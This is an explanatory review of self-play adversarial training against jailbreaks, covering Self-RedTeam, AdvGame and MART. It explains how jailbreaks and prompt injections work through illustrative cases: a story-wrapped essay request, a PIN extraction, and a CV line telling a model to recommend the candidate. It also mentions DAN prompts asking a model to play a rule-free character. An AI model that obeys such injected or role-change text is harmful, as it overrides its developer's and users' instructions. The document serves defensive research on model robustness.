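# Self-play jailbreak generation for adversarial training of language models, and whether the robustness holds against human attackers

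## Jailbreaks, red teaming and adversarial training

Self-play jailbreak generation is a way to make language models harder to attack. One model learns to write inputs that make another misbehave, while the other learns to resist them. Since both keep learning, the attacks should get harder as the defence improves. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text, and now often act on what they read by running code, sending email or browsing the web. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and to give some people's instructions priority over others'. Attackers look for inputs that get around that training.

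### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains an AI homework tutor never to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks for an essay and the tutor refuses. The pupil then jailbreaks the tutor by asking for a short story in which a character reads her whole essay aloud, and the tutor writes the story, including the essay.

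Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *SoK*, a survey of the field. The attacker takes a request the model would refuse, transforms it and sends the result. A judge, which can be a person, a simple program or another language model, then decides whether the attack succeeded. It compares the reply with the *original* request, because the transformed version may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

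Prompt injection breaks a different kind of rule. It is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey, and the content of those instructions can be harmless. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the text. For example, a company might give its chatbot a PIN and tell it never to reveal the number, and a customer might type a message that makes the chatbot reveal it. The PIN is not harmful content, but the customer has overridden the company's instruction.

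In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and so doesn't need access to the chat window. In a mild example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an employer asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV, to which the candidate has added a line telling the model to recommend them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) was an early demonstration of such attacks against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat, and listed data theft among the possible consequences.

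Sources define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to attacks by someone other than the user or the AI, which excludes the PIN case. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on an attack-writing model of the same name, includes both kinds and treats jailbreaks as a separate class. A model that resists jailbreaks could still obey an instruction in a CV, so a good score on either class of attack is weak evidence about the other.

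### Why safety training leaves gaps

The standard explanation for jailbreaks comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two causes.

One explanation for why jailbreaks work is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it would go against the model's training to follow instructions and continue the text. Asking for a harmful essay inside a short story works in roughly this way.

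The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers a much wider range of text than its safety training does. As a result, the model can process some unusual formats, encodings and languages for which its safety training included no examples of refusals. It may answer a forbidden request written in one of these forms.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea by using it to build new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which is a better test than explaining known attacks after the fact. Their requests included 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work, the kind of example that had informed the models' safety training. At least one new attack succeeded on each of those 32 requests and on over 96% of the requests overall. Both models are now very old, so these percentages shouldn't be taken to describe current systems.

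Wei and colleagues' argument has held up better than their numbers. They argued that making models bigger would not remove the conflict between objectives, and could widen the gap between what a model understands and what its safety training covers, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the point in terms of overfitting: safety training uses fairly little data, so the model learns the patterns in that data and fails on unfamiliar ones. It also hypothesizes that attacks a model resists individually may still work in combination.

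Prompt injection also works because the employer's question and the candidate's CV are both just text to a language model. Developers try to fix this with an instruction hierarchy. They mark which text carries authority and train the model to put system and developer instructions first, then the user's, then web pages and tool outputs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts how far such fixes can go, because it argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". If that is right, training can make injections rarer, but there is no clear boundary for it to enforce.

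### Learning from a score, and learning from the worst case

Most of the training in the following sections is reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a judge gives it a score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Nobody has to write the correct answers in advance, which suits safety work, where it is easier to collect malicious prompts and score the replies than to write a perfect reply to each one. The judge is the weak point, because the model learns whatever earns a high score, even when the judge scores badly.

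Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made to defeat it. The idea comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers had found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier get the label wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a single problem with an attacker inside it:

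$$\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname*{average}_{(x,\,y)}\ \Big[\ \max_{\delta \in S}\ L(x+\delta,\ y;\ \theta)\ \Big]$$

In the formula, x is an image and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to the image from a set S of permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a tiny amount. The inner "max" means that the attacker picks the δ that makes the loss L, a measure of how wrong the classifier is, as large as possible. The outer "min" means that the defender then adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over all the images.

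To generate each attack, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point among the permitted changes to an image. They then repeatedly moved each pixel in the direction that raised the loss, bringing the result back within the permitted set whenever it left. They trained the network on the altered image with its correct label. Against the strongest attacks they tried, the best network for handwritten digits still classified more than 89% of images correctly, while the one for small colour photographs managed 46%, even though these were the mathematically defined attacks the method was designed to resist.

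If training drives the worst-case loss close to zero, it guarantees that no permitted change will fool the network. Two parts of this guarantee fail when the inputs are text instead of images.

The set S of permitted attacks is harder to define for text than for images. A tiny change to the pixels is easy to specify, but a jailbreak can be any text of any length, so there is no natural set of attacks for the guarantee to cover. Searching for attacks is also harder, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly and see whether the loss goes up, but a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Some algorithms search for harmful strings of characters, but Wallace and colleagues point out that they often need access to the model's internals, use many queries and transfer poorly to new models.

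A second language model takes over the attacker's job inside the brackets and writes its attacks in ordinary language. The defence can only be as good as the search for attacks. If the attacker misses the worst input, the defender trains on something milder, and the loss looks small because the attack was weak. This explains the appeal of an attacker that keeps improving, and of the game-theoretic argument about what happens once neither side can improve further.

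### From human red teams to machine attackers

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to 1960s American military simulations that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For language models, it first meant paying people to send hostile messages to a chatbot and examine its replies. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes one of the larger early efforts, which produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

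That is a small amount of training data for so much manual work. Earlier the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* for automating the work, because hand-written tests are expensive, which limits both how many failures people find and how varied those failures are. In their system, built at DeepMind, one language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a smaller classifier decided whether each answer was offensive. This structure of attacker, target and judge has stayed the same ever since. The experiment measured only offensive replies, not jailbreaks or prompt injection in the sense used here.

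In the simplest version, the researchers prompted the attacker model for a list of questions without changing its weights. The chatbot answered each of half a million questions once, and 18,444 of its replies (3.7%) were offensive. The researchers then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when the classifier scored the chatbot's reply as more offensive. They also penalized the attacker for straying too far from how it wrote at the start. When they lowered that penalty, more than 40% of the replies were offensive.

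The attacker achieved this apparent tenfold improvement by finding one line of questioning that worked and repeating it, which the reward had encouraged. The same word appeared in 78% of its questions. With a stronger penalty, Perez and colleagues generated questions that were about as effective and varied as those that paid people had written for an earlier dataset.

The machine's tests and the human ones found different problems, though. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies in the machine's tests, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. The human questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for those from the trained attacker models. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other, which is a fair reading and a more modest claim than that machines can replace people altogether.

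Near the end of the paper, they suggested what is essentially self-play, training the attacker and the target together to repeatedly find and fix failures. They did not test this.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) still described automated red teamers as good at generating many attacks, but prone either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work.

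Developers kept trying to train attacker models because the alternative was worse. Wallace and colleagues describe the usual method before their work, in which developers collected attacks from human red teamers, prompted models and real incidents, then rewarded the model for resisting them. Such collections are small by the standards of model training, so the model soon overfits. It learns to recognise those particular attacks and stays vulnerable to different ones. A person may need hours to find a good new attack, which can stop being useful for training almost at once. A trained attacker can keep generating new attacks for as long as there is computing power to run it.

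### How to count a successful attack

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. The term covers at least two measures, and their values can differ enormously.

The same attack results can give very different success rates depending on whether they are counted per attempt or per scenario. Suppose an attacker gets ten tries at each of ten scenarios, each with its own goal, and succeeds exactly once in eight of them and never in the other two. The rate per attempt is 8 out of 100, or 8%. The rate per scenario, where one success is enough, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. If all eight successes fell in a single scenario, the rate per attempt would still be 8%, but the rate per scenario would be 10%.

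More tries also push up the figure per scenario all by themselves. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Over 392 tries, the chance is 98%. The formula assumes that tries are independent, so it does not describe an adaptive attack, where the attacker revises each try in response to the last.

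In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The higher-scoring method had been allowed 392 responses per request and the other only one. They also sent an older open model plain requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88% with a similar number of tries, although under a different judge. A good deal of the apparent success of jailbreak methods in this literature may therefore come from repeated tries rather than from the methods themselves.

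Studies define attack success rate differently. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as the share of attempts that succeed, while Chouldechova and colleagues say it normally reflects the share of goals met. Wallace and colleagues use both definitions in the same paper. Both are valid, but they suit different threats. The share of goals met suits an attacker who can keep trying, while the share of successful attempts is closer to the risk from a malicious web page that a model reads once. A reported rate is almost meaningless without the number of attempts allowed.

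The choice of judge can change the measured success rate just as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. When the judge was a program that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attacks succeeded on 96.0% of requests, with up to four tries each. When the judge was a language model that checked whether the reply gave specific and convincing help, the rate was 2.7%. They also read the 50 replies from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The same or similar judges assign rewards during training, so this kind of error can affect what the attacker learns as well as its reported success rate.

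### Two separate questions

Two questions about self-play remain. The first is whether the defender gets better at resisting the attacker it trained against. The second is whether it also gets better at resisting people, who took no part in the training and can try anything they think of.

A model that resists the attacker it was trained against may still be vulnerable to human attackers. For example, the attacker from 2022 put the same word into 78% of its questions. A defender could learn to be careful around that word, and the attack success rate would fall steeply, but a person who never thought of using the word would notice no difference.

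## The game between attacker and defender, and what its equilibrium guarantees

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used game theory to argue that if an attacker and a defender train against each other until neither can improve, the defender will answer every prompt safely. Their short proof relies on several assumptions that are hard to satisfy with real language models, and it covers jailbreaks but not prompt injection.

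### The zero-sum game

In each round, the attacker writes a prompt x and the defender reads it and writes an answer y. A reward model, which acts as the judge, gives the pair a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. A harmful answer scores −1. A safe answer scores 0 or more, with higher scores for more helpful answers. Training pushes the defender to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. One side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game:

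$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \operatorname*{average}_{x\sim\pi_A,\ \ y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\ \big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here π_A is the attacker's policy, the probability that it writes each possible prompt, and π_D is the defender's policy, the probability that it gives each possible answer to a given prompt. The formula closely resembles the one Mądry and colleagues wrote for images, but it uses a score instead of a loss, and a language model searches for the attacks.

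A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. A player who switched to always playing rock would still only break even on average.

### Why every prompt scores at least zero

Theorem 1 in the paper states that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe. It assumes that a refusal always scores 0, because refusing is safe but unhelpful. The argument has three steps:

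1. Call the average score at equilibrium V. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would score 0. No switch can raise the defender's score at equilibrium, so V must already be at least 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending one particular prompt every time. No switch can push the score below V, so the defender must score at least V on that prompt.
3. Step 2 works for any prompt at all. Every prompt therefore scores at least V, which is at least 0.

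Liu and colleagues present this as a proof by contradiction. If some prompt scored −1, the attacker could send it every time and lower the average score to −1, and the defender would then do better by refusing.

The result covers every prompt the attacker could send, including those it never sends. If this held in practice, the result would also apply to human attackers, because the attacker could have sent anything a person might type.

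The theorem does not guarantee a useful model, though. If the attacker only sends requests for which no answer scores better than a refusal, a defender that refuses everything, including harmless requests such as cake recipes, is at equilibrium.

### An average can hide harmful answers

In the proof, the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. The score for a prompt is then either −1 or at least 0, and a score of at least 0 means the answer is safe. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, as Liu and colleagues' models did during training, so the same prompt can get different answers, and the theorem then limits only their average score.

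Liu and colleagues do not discuss this case, but simple arithmetic shows the problem. Say the attacker always sends a request for which the best possible score is 0, and the defender refuses it. There is also a second prompt, which the attacker never sends. The defender answers that one safely and helpfully 60% of the time, scoring +1, and harmfully 40% of the time, scoring −1. Its average score on the second prompt is

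$$0.6\times(+1)\;+\;0.4\times(-1)\;=\;+0.2$$

The attacker already holds the score to 0, so switching to the second prompt would only help the defender. The defender can't gain by fixing its answers to the second prompt, because that prompt never comes up. If every other prompt also averages at least 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, even though 40% of the answers to one prompt are harmful. A person who found that prompt and tried it five times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

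More generally, suppose V is 0 and every safe answer to some prompt scores s. The share of harmful answers h can then be as high as

$$h=\frac{s}{1+s}$$

This bound is one half when safe answers score 1, and zero when the only safe answer is a refusal. The guarantee is therefore loosest on prompts where the model can be both safe and very helpful.

A stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, would rule this example out because it requires the defender to give its best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Theorem 1 assumes only a Nash equilibrium. Training also gives the defender no direct feedback on prompts that never come up, so it would have to generalise from the ones that do.

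### Where real training departs from the theorem

The theorem counts an answer as safe if the judge gives it a score of at least 0. A defender at equilibrium can therefore still give a harmful answer if the judge wrongly scores it as safe. Judges can be badly wrong, as Nguyen and colleagues' translation jailbreaks showed, and training rewards the defender for any answer that the judge overrates.

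Step 2 of the proof requires an attacker that can send any prompt. The attacker that Liu and colleagues train is a language model that rewrites requests from a dataset, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing. It gets one message per round, while a person can build up to a harmful request over a long conversation. If the attacker can't produce a particular prompt, the equilibrium doesn't limit how badly the defender answers it. The theorem isn't evidence that robustness transfers to human attackers, because it assumes the trained attacker can already write everything a human attacker would.

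Training also has to reach the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in practice and that their theorem does not show that training converges. Getting close would be nearly as good, because if neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching policy, the same steps show that every prompt scores at least −2ε on average. But measuring ε means finding the attacker's best possible switch, which requires searching all prompts for the worst one, the problem self-play was supposed to solve. Self-play can also cycle without converging. The definition of equilibrium requires that each player can change its policy independently, which neither can do in Liu and colleagues' system because a single shared model plays both roles.

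The rewards used in training differ from those in the theorem too. To stop the defender from learning to refuse everything, Liu and colleagues include harmless requests, which the attacker rewrites to look suspicious. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmful, and another depending on whether it refused when it should have. The paper leaves the two amounts open. With both set to 1, the defender's scores are:

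| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer that isn't a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer that isn't a refusal | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 |

A refusal can now score above 0 but never below it, so step 1 still holds. The last row is a problem because a harmful answer to a prompt the judge labels harmless scores 0, the same as a refusal, so a score of 0 no longer implies safety. Giving harm more weight than refusal would fix this.

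Liu and colleagues also add what they call reward-shaping terms. Both players earn a bonus for using the right output format, and the attacker earns another if the judge gives its rewritten prompt the same label, harmful or harmless, as the original. These bonuses aren't subtracted from the other player's reward, so the full game isn't zero-sum.

In their appendix, they try to preserve the theorem by treating the bonuses as rules about which policies are allowed. For example, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They claim that the theorem then applies "verbatim", which seems too strong. Step 1 requires a defender that can switch to refusing everything, which the new rules forbid. Step 2 requires an attacker that can send one harmful prompt every time, which may also break the rules. A defender that refuses harmful prompts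 and answers harmless ones could replace the one in step 1, but the proof would then depend on the defender being able to tell the two apart, which jailbreaks are designed to prevent.

Training can't enforce such rules exactly, so the bonuses act as soft penalties for breaking them. Liu and colleagues argue in the appendix that sufficiently large penalties bring the result close to the equilibrium. As evidence that theirs were large enough, they note that the share of rounds in which the defender avoided a harmful answer settled near 100% during training. This evidence is weak, because a defender facing a weak attacker would get the same result.

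### A game that is not zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) abandoned the zero-sum form in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which presents AdvGame, their system for dealing with jailbreaks. They object that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's job too easy. An attacker that wins whenever the defender does badly can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither safe nor useful. The defender then practices resisting confusion instead of jailbreaks.

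This objection applies only partly to Liu and colleagues' rewards. If their judge labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, a gibberish reply to a harmful prompt scores 0 in the table above. That is better for the attacker than a refusal but worse than a harmful answer, so the attacker can still gain from a real jailbreak.

AdvGame begins with a request that the dataset labels as harmful or harmless, and the attacker rewrites it. On a harmful request, the defender earns its reward by deflecting, which means engaging with the user and offering safe, related information without giving what they asked for. A flat refusal counts as a poor deflection. On a harmless request, the defender earns its reward by complying. The attacker's rewards are the other way round:

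| Original request | Defender's reward is for | Attacker's reward is for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
| Harmless | Compliance | Deflection |

The attacker and defender still have opposing incentives whenever an answer clearly complies or clearly deflects, but neither benefits from gibberish any longer. The attacker has to make a harmful request look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful.

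Paulus and colleagues also changed how the judge gives its verdicts, because language models are better at comparing two answers than at giving each a reliable score. A round of training works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a request, and the judge checks that each keeps the original meaning. A version that doesn't can never win.
2. The defender writes two answers to each valid version, and the judge picks the better one.
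3. The judge compares the two versions by looking at the defender's better answer to each, and picks the version that worked better for the attacker.
4. Training makes the winning texts more likely and the losing ones less likely.

Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and defender. They argue that being able to write harmful attacks when prompted makes a model unsafe to use as a defender. In their Llama experiments, the attacker had its safety training removed because the ordinary version refused to write attacks.

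AdvGame has an equilibrium too, but it offers a different kind of assurance. Each side maximizes its reward R minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from its starting model. If the defender can choose its answers to each prompt separately, its best policy is unique:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R/\beta\big)$$

This covers every prompt, which closes the gap in the 60/40 example. However, every answer the starting model could give keeps a nonzero probability. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1, so if a harmful answer's reward is 1 lower than a safe answer's, its odds relative to the safe one fall by a factor of about 22,000. Harmful answers could become very rare, but the equilibrium does not rule them out, and the paper has no counterpart to Theorem 1.

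A further limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the real defender has less information than the defender in the formula. The reward depends on whether the original request was harmful. The formula gives the defender this information, but the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to guess. If the attacker can turn a harmful request and a harmless one into the same text, no defender can respond correctly to both.

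### What AdvGame achieved

Paulus and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and compared them with the original models and with Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' method. They used static tests, which replay fixed jailbreaks, and two automated adaptive attacks. PAIR uses a language model to revise its attacks after reading the replies, while GCG uses the target model's internals to search for character strings that work. The table's static rows show the percentage of fixed prompts that drew a harmful reply, and its adaptive rows show the percentage of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded under the default settings of HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests.

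| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (static) | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak (static) | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN (static) | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR (adaptive) | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| GCG (adaptive) | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
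| Suspicious-looking but harmless prompts answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

The drop on PAIR is impressive because PAIR adapts to the defended model. But PAIR is also a language model that writes readable English, much like the attacker AdvGame trained against. GCG's strings, which are not readable English, still succeeded on about a quarter of the requests. Paulus and colleagues say they designed the defence for readable attacks.

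The paper gives too little attention to its results on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Many of them tell the model to play a character with no rules. AdvGame worked well against them on Qwen but barely helped on Llama. Three other defences, applied to the closely related Llama 3 8B, held these attacks to a success rate of 1% or less. So a model can do well against an adaptive machine attacker and still be vulnerable to old, publicly known human jailbreaks. No people attacked the trained models directly.

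Llama also answered far fewer harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, down from 98.8% to 69.9%. On XSTest, another over-refusal test, which uses harmless questions containing alarming words, it improved slightly, from 84.4% to 88.0%. Paulus and colleagues blame a weak Llama attacker that rarely produced convincing harmless lookalikes for the defender to practise on. They note that Self-RedTeam had the same problem on Llama. But they trained that version themselves, and Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own Llama model on the same benchmark, so the comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam. General ability barely changed, with both models staying within 0.2 points of their original scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

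None of this shows that dropping the zero-sum form was what helped, because AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways and Paulus and colleagues ran no experiment that changed only this. Their closest experiment used a version of AdvGame that kept separate models and the new rewards but had the judge score each answer individually, as Self-RedTeam does. On Qwen, this version's attack success rate was only slightly lower than Self-RedTeam's on HarmBench (14.9% against 16.8%) but much lower on WildJailbreak (22.3% against 41.1%).

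They also removed parts of AdvGame one at a time, again on Qwen and using only static tests. The full system had an attack success rate of 8.5% on WildJailbreak. Scoring answers individually instead of in pairs raised that rate to 30.8%. In a separate test, generating the training texts with only the latest version of each model, instead of a running average of recent versions, raised it to 49.5%.

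In one test of self-play, the attacker learned to format its output correctly but never learned to jailbreak. The attack success rate rose only to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, and from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. Paulus and colleagues conclude that training the attacker is important. It did help, but most of the drop from the original model's 69.6% on WildJailbreak occurred even when the attacker got no better at jailbreaking.

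## Self-play training in small open models

Liu and colleagues implemented their game as Self-RedTeam, which gives the shared model different instructions for each role. They used it to train open models small enough for training to finish in a few hours, and tested the models on jailbreaks but not on prompt injection.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

Take the homework tutor that should never write a pupil's essay. A round of training would go as follows:

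1. The training program picks a seed, which is a plain request from a dataset. A harmful seed might ask for a finished essay, and a harmless one for advice on planning an essay.
2. The model, playing the attacker, first reasons about how to rewrite the seed. The program hides this reasoning from the defender.
3. The attacker then writes its prompt. It should disguise a harmful seed without changing what the seed asks for, and make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless.
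4. The same model, now playing the defender, reads the prompt, reasons in private and answers.
5. A judge reads the prompt and the answer, but not the reasoning, and gives three verdicts: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
6. The program converts the verdicts into a reward for each role and uses both rewards to update the shared weights.

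Half of the seeds skip the attacker and go straight to the defender, so that it also practises on plain requests.

Each role's reward is the sum of several parts:

| Part | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Gains if the answer is harmless, loses if it is harmful | The reverse |
| Refusal | Gains for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, loses for doing the opposite | The reverse |
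| Format | Gains for keeping reasoning and answer separate, loses otherwise | Same rule |
| Faithfulness | Nothing | Gains if the judge gives the rewrite the same label as the seed, loses otherwise |

Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing, and a test that counted only successful attacks wouldn't reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with an existing defence called LLM-LAT. LLM-LAT made Llama more resistant to jailbreaks than self-play did, but the resulting model answered only 0.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

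Harmless seeds help only if the attacker keeps them harmless, but the rewards favor making them harmful. If the harm and refusal rewards are both 1, the attacker can get +2 when a harmful prompt draws a harmful answer, but never more than 0 on a harmless prompt. An attacker trained only to win would therefore turn harmless seeds into harmful requests, and the defender would go back to refusing everything.

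The faithfulness reward deters that switch only if it is large enough. If it is also worth 1, a successful switch earns 2 − 1 = 1 and the best result without switching earns 0 + 1 = 1, so the reward favors neither. The check also compares only labels, so a rewrite on a completely different topic would pass if the judge still labeled it harmful.

The last step in the round needs some care, because one set of weights is learning from opposite rewards. Training works with advantages, which measure how much better an output did than comparable outputs. A positive advantage makes an output more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Liu and colleagues subtract a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, then calculate advantages separately for each role. Leaving out some technical details, the formula is

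$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\text{reward}-\text{average for that role}}{\text{standard deviation for that role}}$$

Suppose the defender wins nine of ten rounds, getting +2 for each win and −2 for the loss, while the attacker gets the reverse. If training pooled the two roles' rewards, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 2. Each of the nine failed attacks would then get an advantage of −1 and the successful one +1, so the attacker would mostly learn to avoid the attacks it had tried.

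Taken alone, the attacker's rewards average −1.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The successful attack now gets +3 and each failure gets about −0.33, so the success counts for as much as the nine failures combined. Liu and colleagues call this separation critical, but they don't test training without it in any of their ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system).

### What Self-RedTeam achieved

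Liu and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 at 3B, 7B and 14B (billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of that Llama model with its safety behaviour removed. They drew 26,000 seeds from the WildJailbreak dataset, half of them harmful. The judge was WildGuard, a 7B model built to classify prompts and answers.

The training data also included 30,000 ordinary requests, with answers from the starting model, to preserve the model's conversational ability. A comparison model trained on the same auxiliary data but played only the defender, against a fixed set of prompts.

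The table gives attack success rates on two static tests, as percentages of prompts. Each model answered each prompt once, with randomness turned off. The WildJailbreak test uses harmful requests disguised in jailbreak prompts, taken from a separate part of the dataset that supplied the seeds.

| Model | WildJailbreak: original | WildJailbreak: fixed prompts | WildJailbreak: self-play | HarmBench: original | HarmBench: fixed prompts | HarmBench: self-play |
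|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 26.5 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 65.4 | 26.0 | 22.1 |

Self-play beat the fixed prompts on WildJailbreak for every model. On the 14B model, it cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 37.2%, while the fixed prompts cut it to 50.5%. The advantage was less reliable on HarmBench, where self-play did slightly worse than the fixed prompts on Qwen 7B and the ordinary Llama model.

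Most of the improvement comes from training on fixed prompts, which doesn't require an attacker. Attack success against the 14B model on WildJailbreak fell by 37 percentage points, and training on fixed prompts accounts for 23.7 of those. On the ordinary Llama model, it accounts for about 90% of the drop.

The comparison also favours self-play more than it first appears. Liu and colleagues describe the fixed prompts as static attacks, but from their description of the data, these prompts seem to be the plain seeds with no jailbreak around them. Apparently, only the self-play model trained on disguised requests. This makes it hard to tell whether the defender benefits from an attacker that learns, or would do just as well with any model that can disguise a request.

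Adaptive attacks gave mixed results. After training, PAIR's success rate against the 14B model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks by combining and mutating earlier ones, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. Neither test used WildGuard, the training judge, so these gains can't come only from the model learning that judge's quirks.

X-Teaming was much harder to stop. It plans an attack over several messages, so no single message has to contain the whole harmful request. Liu and colleagues ran it on 50 harmful requests, with ten plans for each and three messages per plan. Its success rate fell only from 76% to 66% on the 14B model and from 88% to 80% on the 7B model. Those drops are five and four requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. The rate fell more on the 3B model, from 88% to 62%.

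A plausible reason for the difference is that one-message rounds never train the defender to recognise when a series of innocent-looking questions is leading to something harmful.

The auxiliary data has a drawback too, since the 14B model resisted jailbreaks better without it. Self-play without the data cut attack success on WildJailbreak to 27.2%, ten points lower than the full system. But the model also became much worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model, dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the data brought the win rate back up to 38.1%.

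The hidden reasoning seems to have caused most of that damage. When Liu and colleagues removed both the reasoning and the auxiliary data, the 14B model kept a win rate of 37.7% and had an attack success rate of 30.8%. On Qwen, this simpler version of Self-RedTeam resisted more WildJailbreak attacks than the full version and was about as good at conversation. The reasoning mattered more for Llama, which answered 85.2% of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts with it and only 52.8% without it.

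Each run used four H200 graphics processors. Without the auxiliary data, self-play took 2 hours 43 minutes on Llama, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for the fixed prompts. On Qwen 7B, the times were 2 hours 14 minutes and 1 hour 33 minutes. Self-play took 44% to 47% longer because the model has to write attacks as well as answer them. With the auxiliary data, the difference disappeared on Llama and fell to about 15% on Qwen. These runs use little compute by the standards of model training, and because the attacker and defender share weights, there is no second model to store.

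### Taking turns: MART and SEAS

Self-RedTeam updates both roles at every step. Older systems such as MART (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) collected a large batch of attacks, updated the models, and then started another round. Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), who developed a successor in *SEAS*, say that MART selected cases where the target had answered safely and trained it on those answers. A target trained this way does not learn directly from the attacks that succeed against it.

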